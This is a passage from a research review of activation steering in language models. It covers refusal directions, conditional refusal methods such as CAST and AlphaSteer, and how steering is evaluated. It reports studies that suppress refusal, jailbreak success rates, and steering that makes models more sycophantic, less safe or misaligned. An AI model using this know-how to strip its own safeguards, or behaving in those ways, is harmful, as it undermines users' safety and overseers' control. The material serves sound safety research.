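Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones. This may be because their hidden states have more room for separate directions, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. In the highest-dimensional cones, more of the sampled directions had weak effects.

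Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction doesn't change the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the other direction at any layer.

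They found several directions that were independent in this sense, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, their effects added up, which suggests that the directions act on different parts of the refusal mechanism.

To check that the model itself uses such trained directions, the researchers showed that some text inputs reduce activation along one of the independent directions without any steering, which makes that direction less likely to be an artefact of the search. However, they trained all the directions on the same target responses, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

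### Judging harm and declining

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models have one direction for judging harm and another for refusing. They compared hidden states from an earlier and a later point in processing a request. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests at the earlier point and other accepted requests at the later point. Similarly, refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at first and other refused requests later.

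The researchers computed a mean-difference vector for harmfulness from the earlier states and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests, so measuring refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the two directions.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction makes it decline without changing that judgement.

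This test has a problem, because a push towards refusal would also favour the word "No". In the comments on a LessWrong post presenting *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a real refusal would mean declining to answer the question. One of the researchers replied that the direction promotes words that mean refusal, and that these words vary with the context.

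In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the unsteered model correctly answers "Certainly" for a harmful request, and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". This supports the reader's concern, since the direction seems to push towards "No" whatever the right answer is. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it can't show that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgement.

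Comparing hidden states gives better evidence for a separate judgement, because it doesn't depend on the choice of answer words. The researchers also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal signal of harmfulness. The harmfulness direction varied more between types of risk than the refusal direction did.

A model that refuses a harmless request may therefore still represent it as harmless. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, which classifies requests from the harmfulness signal without steering the model. On harmful requests that use persuasion, Latent Guard was 75% accurate with Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety model, was 17.8% accurate. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused.

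### Different reasons for declining

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that are incomplete or ask for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate mean-difference directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a human.

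In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for different categories of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Most of the directions were computed using the same set of harmless examples, which would tend to make them more alike, so the differences probably come from the categories. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

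Joad and colleagues then added each direction to three models and tested them on 100 requests that should be refused and 100 harmless ones. They chose the requests so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table shows the share of each group refused after steering, with the harmless group second.

| Direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
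| Professional advice | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Unsupported requests | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Almost every direction made the models refuse nearly everything. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect on Llama and almost no effect on Qwen's refusal rates. None of the directions helped the models tell the two groups apart, since refusals rose about equally in both. For the other directions, most refusal rates are so close to 100% that they may not reflect differences in how well the directions work at lower strengths.

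The directions did affect how the models declined. Steering with the direction for human-like questions made a model stress that it was not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one for professional advice produced disclaimers.

An analysis with sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama suggests why such different directions have similar effects. A small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to certain topics or styles. Joad and colleagues conclude that each direction is a different mixture of these features. Geometry may also explain part of the result. If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a shared refusal direction, adding 10 units of it adds 5 units along the shared direction, which may be enough to have a similar effect.

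The 11 categories also differ in topic, which could make their directions look more distinct than the refusals themselves are. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 matched sets of four requests. In one kind of set, a user asks for someone's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional, because there is nothing to know, or if the person is real and the number is private. Each of these two requests is paired with a nearly identical one that the model should answer.

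They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and versions they had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is higher than the typical values in Joad and colleagues' study, perhaps because the requests were better matched.

Probes trained on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a shared mechanism first triggers refusal and later layers then determine the reason, but probe accuracy alone can't establish this order.

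*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the refusal direction to cases where a question is ambiguous or the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

### How many dimensions does refusal need?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, turned the disagreement about a single direction into a measurement. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that control it reliably. To measure control, they use a steerability score, which counts a response as a success only if it is also coherent:

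score when adding = average of (refuses × coherent)

score when removing = average of ((1 − refuses) × coherent)

An LLM judge marks each response 1 or 0 for refusal and 1 or 0 for coherence. If a model refuses 8 of 10 harmless questions after a direction is added, but one refusal is garbled, the score is 70% because only 7 responses are coherent refusals. A behaviour has t dimensions if both scores rise as the number of directions increases to t and then level off.

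The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one, two, three and five directions. For safety refusals, a single direction had nearly the full effect on both models, as Arditi and colleagues had found. Different ways of computing the direction often worked about equally well.

They also studied instructed refusal, in which the model declines harmless questions because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. Even five directions didn't control it reliably. Removing them had little effect on refusal in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the behaviour but often made the text incoherent. Directions from safety refusals also did little to suppress instructed refusal, so the two kinds of refusal probably depend on different mechanisms.

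It is less certain that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues took the directions for safety refusal from requests, but took those for instructed refusal from complete answers. Ye and colleagues found that states from the end of a complete answer usually make poor steering vectors, although refusal on Gemma was an exception. The directions for instructed refusal may therefore have been worse, and a gradient-based search like that of Wollschläger and colleagues might find a small set that works.

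The five-dimensional cones are compatible with the finding that safety refusal has one dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues measured how many dimensions the working directions span, while Wang and colleagues measured how many directions an operator needs to use at once. If every direction in a cone works alone, the operator needs only one, however many dimensions the cone has.

The claim that one direction is enough to control safety refusals has held up well, although evidence suggests that more than one such direction exists. The evidence that a safety direction is necessary is weaker for other kinds of refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed one, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests with missing information or unsupported demands.

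### Refusing only harmful requests

A plain refusal vector is of little practical use as a safeguard, because it makes a model decline harmless requests too. Conditional activation steering, or CAST, uses a gate to add the vector only when a request meets a condition. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors, a refusal vector v and a condition vector c that represents a type of request:

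h′ = h + f(s) αv

Here, s is the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and the part of h that lies along c. If h is (1, 2) and c is (1, 0), the part along c is (1, 0) and s is about 0.45. The gate f is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The method checks the condition once, when the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the method adds the refusal vector throughout the response.

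For the harmfulness condition, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with ordinary instructions. They then searched for the threshold that best separated the two groups. The table shows how often seven models refused 450 new harmful prompts (listed first) and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
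| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3, 4B | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT, 7B | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta, 7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro, 8B | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil, 8B | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |

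CAST kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and removed nearly all the over-refusal. For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B without steering refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

An operator can also combine conditions so that a model refuses, for example, both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse every subject except one, such as health. This reversal worked better when the allowed subject was very different from the others.

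However, the harmless test prompts were easy. They came from Alpaca, the same collection of ordinary instructions that the researchers had used to set the threshold, and one asks for two countries that use the euro. The right threshold also varies between models. It was between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, so each model needs its own search.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid a threshold altogether. Their method replaces the fixed vector with a matrix M, so that the change depends on the hidden state:

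h′ = h + αMh

Ideally, Mh is zero for harmless requests and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Suppose two harmless requests have the hidden states (3, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful one has (3, 2). If M ignores the first number and multiplies r by half of the second, adding Mh to each state leaves the harmless ones unchanged and shifts the harmful one by r.

This works because the second number is always zero in harmless states. Directions in which harmless states are always zero form the null space. In a real model, harmless states have at least a small component in every direction, so AlphaSteer treats the directions with the smallest components as the null space. It then fits M by linear regression within these directions so that M maps harmful states close to r.

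The researchers tested AlphaSteer against seven types of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusal training. They measured over-refusal with XSTest's safe questions, which resemble harmful ones. The table also gives accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

| Model | Method | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest questions answered | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 48.0% | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
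| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal vector | 100.0% | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 20.6% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unsteered | 24.7% | 82.0% | 44% | 79% |
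| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 43% | 79% |

Models steered with AlphaSteer refused nearly as many jailbreaks as those steered with the plain vector, and over-refusal rose by less than 3 percentage points. AlphaSteer was less reliable on Llama, where one of the seven types of jailbreak still succeeded 37% of the time.

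CAST answered most XSTest questions but failed every maths problem. Sheng and colleagues think its condition wrongly classed the problems as harmful. They are a rival group, and tuning the threshold with some maths problems among the harmless examples might have prevented the failure. Still, the result shows that a condition that works on ordinary instructions can fail on a different kind of harmless text.

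AlphaSteer could have a similar weakness. The null space protects only hidden states that resemble those of the harmless prompts used to compute it, so AlphaSteer could still add part of the refusal vector to the hidden states of an unusual harmless request. The researchers note that they did not test large models or reasoning models.

### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model's written chain of thought partly determines whether the model refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they held the chain of thought fixed and steered against refusal, the outcome changed in only 39% of cases, evidently because the text the model had already written kept influencing its answer.

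Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model depends on both its hidden states and its chain of thought. This fits Kortukov and colleagues' finding that small differences in wording early in the reasoning can change whether a model complies. But the experiment covers only one model and doesn't identify which parts of the reasoning matter. The steered chains of thought seemed to leave out ethical arguments that the unsteered ones contained, but the researchers didn't check all the examples for this.

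Refusal is also harder to measure in reasoning models. Many studies, including the one by Arditi and colleagues, count a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method detected only 36% of the refusals in a set of 50 responses that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, while a safety classifier detected 84%.

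## How is a steering method measured, and what else does it change?

A steering vector can work well on average and still shift the model's behavior the wrong way on a third of inputs. It can also make a model worse at unrelated questions, or change how often it complies with harmful requests. Many tests are too narrow to detect these problems. Most of the evidence comes from open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and one study also includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

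### What a fair test needs

The test prompts must be different from the ones used to build the steering vector. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and the remaining 50% to test it.

Researchers should also choose the steering strength on separate data. If they try a useless vector at ten strengths, at least one will probably beat the unsteered model by chance. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to score it, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

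Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. This control matters because Ward and colleagues found that even random noise can make a reasoning model write "wait" more often.

Evaluations should also have the model write free-form text. Many studies instead use multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". This takes little compute and needs no judge, but a model that picks the sycophantic option may not flatter anyone in conversation. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether steering garbles the model's text, because the model only has to produce one letter.

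Scoring free-form text usually requires an LLM judge, and researchers should compare the judge's ratings with human ratings. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, changing the judge more than doubled one success rate.

A fair comparison tests steering methods at a range of strengths. Suppose one method has a moderate effect and lowers accuracy by 5 points, while another has a strong effect and lowers it by 12. The second might lower accuracy by only 3 points if its strength were reduced to match the first method's effect. Yang and colleagues therefore plot the intended effect against the side effects for every adjustable method.

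### The harmonic-mean score

The most common score for steering a model towards a concept comes from AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. An LLM judge gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2. In Yang and colleagues' version, they mean:

- **Concept (C):** the response does not express the concept (0), partly expresses it (1) or clearly expresses it (2).
- **Instruction (I):** the response is unrelated to the user's instruction (0), loosely related (1) or clearly related (2).
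- **Fluency (F):** the text is not fluent (0), has noticeable errors (1) or has at most minor ones (2).

The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. For ratings of (2, 1, 2), the sum in the brackets is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so the score is 1.5. The table compares the harmonic mean with an ordinary average.

| Concept, instruction, fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
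|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The last two rows show why Wu and colleagues' choice makes sense. A response that mentions the concept but is unreadable has failed, and an ordinary average would give it the same score as a mediocre but usable response.

The score doesn't show which rating was low. A vector too weak to have any effect is rated (0, 2, 2) and one that destroys the text is rated (2, 2, 0), but both score 0. Averaging over responses loses more information. A method that scores 2 on half its responses and 0 on the rest averages 1.0, the same as one whose responses are all rated (1, 1, 1).

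The ratings also cover only the response itself. A fluent, relevant answer can score 2 even if it contains a false fact, and the score doesn't measure whether steering has made the model worse at mathematics or easier to misuse. Yang and colleagues therefore also test knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

### Vectors that backfire on some inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure how much a steering vector's effect varies between inputs. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or its attitude to risky behaviour, and built mean-difference vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

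One measure, called steerability, is calculated for each question from the score of the answer with the behaviour minus the score of the answer without it. This difference is measured at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the results. The slope is positive if steering works as intended and negative if it backfires. Averaging across questions can hide the failures. If one question has a slope of 3 and another has a slope of −1, the average is 1, even though steering backfired on the second question.

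Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Some behaviours had a typical slope close to zero, so the vector hardly affected them.

Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters A and B at random, but steering still often worked better when the target answer had one particular letter, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. There was a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". These biases affect how much steering changes the answer, unlike the familiar tendency of models to prefer a particular letter, so balancing the data doesn't remove them. In some datasets, much of the variation had no known cause.

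Datasets that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that reliability depends more on the behaviour and the examples than on the model.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

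They also tried seven ways of writing the prompts they built the vectors from, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors were often very different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no way of writing the prompts clearly worked best. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to fix an unreliable vector.

A better predictor was whether the differences within the example pairs pointed in similar directions. Steering worked better and backfired less often on datasets where they did. In the earlier two-number example, the differences (1, 0) and (3, −2) average to (2, −1), and both point in nearly the same direction as that average. The differences (1, 3) and (3, −5) have the same average, but (1, 3) points slightly away from it. In a thesis on the same experiments, Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly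 approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

A question counts as a failure if steering shifts the model away from the target answer, even if the model still gives that answer. For example, steering might cut the target answer's lead from 5 points to 4. Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, and the results might differ for longer text. But the studies show that a vector can work on average and still fail on many questions, which matters to an operator who needs it to work on every request.

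### Testing under changed conditions

An operator can't adjust a steering vector for every new prompt, so vectors need to transfer. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average. Transfer tended to be worse when the added text changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot, although this relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

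Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark with pass marks. They choose one strength for each method on separate calibration data and then keep it fixed. A method has to pass three tests:

- **Control.** The average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must also rise by at least 5 points, without too much variation between inputs.
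- **Utility.** Average accuracy on general benchmarks must not fall by more than 2 points.
- **Robustness.** Under the worst of several changed conditions, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its probability.

The changed conditions include a prompt that gives the model a role, answers labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer on the refusal dataset for a mean-difference vector and a vector from a linear probe.

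| Model | Vector | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, role prompt | Steered, new labels | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mean difference | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Probe | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Mean difference | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Probe | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
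| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean difference | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B | Mean difference | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-7B | Probe | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

None of the eight combinations passed the control test, although steering raised the probability of refusal in all of them. The four mean-difference vectors passed the utility test and the four probe vectors failed it. Only the mean-difference vector on Gemma-7B passed the robustness test.

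These pass/fail verdicts make the results look worse than the measured numbers do. A model that already refuses with a probability of 0.65 has to reach 0.80 to pass the control test, and Ding and colleagues chose the pass marks by inspecting development data.

The robustness failures come largely from Base64. Every score with Base64 is close to 0.5, which is what guessing between two options would give. These fairly old models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the test shows little about steering. Gemma-7B was the one model to pass, but only because its score started low. It fell from 0.58 to 0.48, as low as most of the others, and so kept 83% of its value. The role prompt and new labels are more realistic changes, and they moved the scores by at most 0.13, often upwards.

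Yang and colleagues trained 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on English examples, then tested them on free-form responses to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For most methods, the concept still appeared about as often as in English, but the side effects got worse. On Gemma-2-2B, responses became less relevant to the instruction for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, and less fluent for 9.

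The mean-difference vector, for example, raised the concept rating by 0.31 in both English and the other languages. But its loss in the instruction rating grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and its loss in fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58, so it kept only 46% of its gain in the harmonic-mean score. PSR with a separate strength for each token at every layer kept 92%. FLAS, which generates its changes from a written description, kept 43%, mainly because the concept appeared less often.

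### Loss of general ability

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model's style affects its knowledge. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each.

In one study, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B towards 14 styles while the models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each response matched the style and how coherent it was, with 5 as the top rating.

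| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

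Auto Steer changed style more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by about 18 points in the smaller model and about 12 in the larger one. Styles that suit an exam answer lowered accuracy only slightly. When Sprejer and colleagues steered the 8B model to be concise, it still answered 60.8% of the questions correctly. It answered 32.2% correctly when steered to be humorous and 24.7% when steered to be educational and accessible, which is about the same as guessing among four options.

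Some of the loss in accuracy may not come from lost knowledge. Responses without a properly marked answer, which were often incoherent, counted as wrong. The least coherent responses were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent. A garbled answer is as useless to a user as a wrong one, but separating the two helps show whether steering damages the model's knowledge or its ability to write coherently.

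Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so a weaker setting might have kept most of the accuracy. They also did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings, though the accuracy figures don't depend on the judge.

Steering does not always cause such large losses. When Ding and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean-difference vectors changed average accuracy on each of four general benchmarks by 1 point or less. Vectors from principal components lowered accuracy on three of them by 14 to 20 points, even though they often failed to produce the target behaviour.

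### Links between safety behaviours

A vector for one safety behaviour can change others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SteeringSafety* with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some vectors reduced bias or hallucination. Others suppressed refusal, to test how fragile the models' safety training was.

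Siu and colleagues summarise the side effects as the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If steering raises one score by 0.06 and lowers another by 0.08, the entanglement is about 0.07. Squaring the changes stops them from cancelling out, but it also counts improvements as side effects.

Social behaviour was the most fragile area, with scores falling by up to 76%. This area covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Suppressing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic, and in some cases lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Its effect on bias and morality varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B got much worse on both, while Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed.

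Some side effects had no obvious connection to the target behavior. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination also changed how often the models agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions, and these shifts ranged from 25% toward the right to 28% toward the left. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it had been given, the model also became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

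Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, which seems to conflict with the large losses that Sprejer and colleagues found. Differences in steering strength probably explain much of the gap. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount, while Sprejer and colleagues used whatever strength the tool supplied.

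### Safety changes from unrelated vectors

An operator might add a vector for a harmless purpose, such as making a model more open to new experiences, and never test whether the steered model is safe. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors can make models less safe. They built mean-difference vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, then gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to six steered models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B-IT, and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

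On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. A vector for self-awareness was one of the exceptions, raising the rate from 4% to 42% in the 14B Qwen model. The changes were much larger when the requests came with simple jailbreak prompts, ranging from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 50.

The name of a trait was a poor guide to how steering towards it affected safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. The cosine similarity between the vector and the model's refusal direction was a better guide. Vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction increased unsafe answers, and those that pointed partly along it reduced them.

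With one type of jailbreak, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variance between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Each model had only a few vectors (about nine, judging by the reported statistics), so the exact percentages are uncertain. The relationship was steeper in larger Qwen models, which suggests that they are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction.

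The same overlap affected how models responded to harmless requests. A vector for opposing gay rights, which pointed partly along the refusal direction, made Qwen models decline many more of these requests, while the self-awareness vector made them decline fewer. An apparent gain in safety may therefore be over-refusal, so a test that uses harmful requests should always include harmless ones.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering vectors taken from a harmfully fine-tuned model can transfer its misalignment to the model before fine-tuning.

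### Why side effects occur

Steering may have side effects because the directions for different concepts overlap, so moving the hidden state along one also moves it along others. Siu and colleagues suggest that the directions overlap because models represent more concepts than their hidden states have dimensions, which is known as superposition. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

Another explanation is that steering pushes hidden states outside their normal range. Later layers learned to process the states that occur in ordinary text, so an unusual state can produce repetition or nonsense regardless of what the vector represents.

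If a side effect comes from overlapping concepts, reversing the vector should reverse it, and a random vector of the same length should not reproduce it. If it comes from an abnormal hidden state, adding a large vector in almost any direction should cause damage.

Overlap and abnormal states probably both occur, at different steering strengths. Li and colleagues' results fit overlap, because the direction of the safety change depended on how the vector was aligned with refusal. Yang and colleagues' results also fit overlap, because the small gains from weak steering disappeared or reversed when the vector was reversed. The incoherent text in Sprejer and colleagues' experiments looks more like an effect of abnormal states, but they did not test a random change of the same size, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

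### Ways to reduce side effects

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to limit how much steering can change the model. Siu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, and discarded any combination of layer and strength whose average divergence exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, steering often affected refusal and hallucination more strongly, but in many cases the side effects more than doubled.

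They also tried removing the filter and adding a gate like the one in CAST, so that the vector acts only on relevant prompts. For refusal, this gave the full effect of unfiltered steering with side effects close to those of the filtered version. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only minor side effects. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the gate, so the gate switched on too often. A gate also can't prevent side effects on prompts where the vector does act.

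Other remedies change the vector itself. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that steering improves after removing the part of a vector in high-curvature ("sharp") directions. Li and colleagues instead removed the part along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in unsafe answers by 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore causes part of the safety change, but most of the change remained after the removal.

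That is surprising given how well the overlap predicted the size of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also turn the cleaned vector back into a change along the refusal direction. A third possibility is that vectors that overlap with the refusal direction also share some other property that affects safety, and the overlap would then partly be a marker of that property.

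## Does steering beat prompting and fine-tuning at putting a concept into text?

A well-written prompt usually works better than steering for making a model mention a topic or adopt a style. Simple steering vectors score far lower than prompts. The best of the trained vectors get more of the concept into the text than a prompt does, but they also make the answer less relevant to the user's question. Nearly all the evidence comes from two Gemma-2 models released in 2024, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

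### AxBench

Before 2025, most benchmarks for steering covered a few methods and a narrow set of tasks. With AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same material. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept is an automatically generated label for an SAE feature, such as "programming code contains syntactic errors". Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include the concept, and the Gemma model itself wrote 72 ordinary ones.

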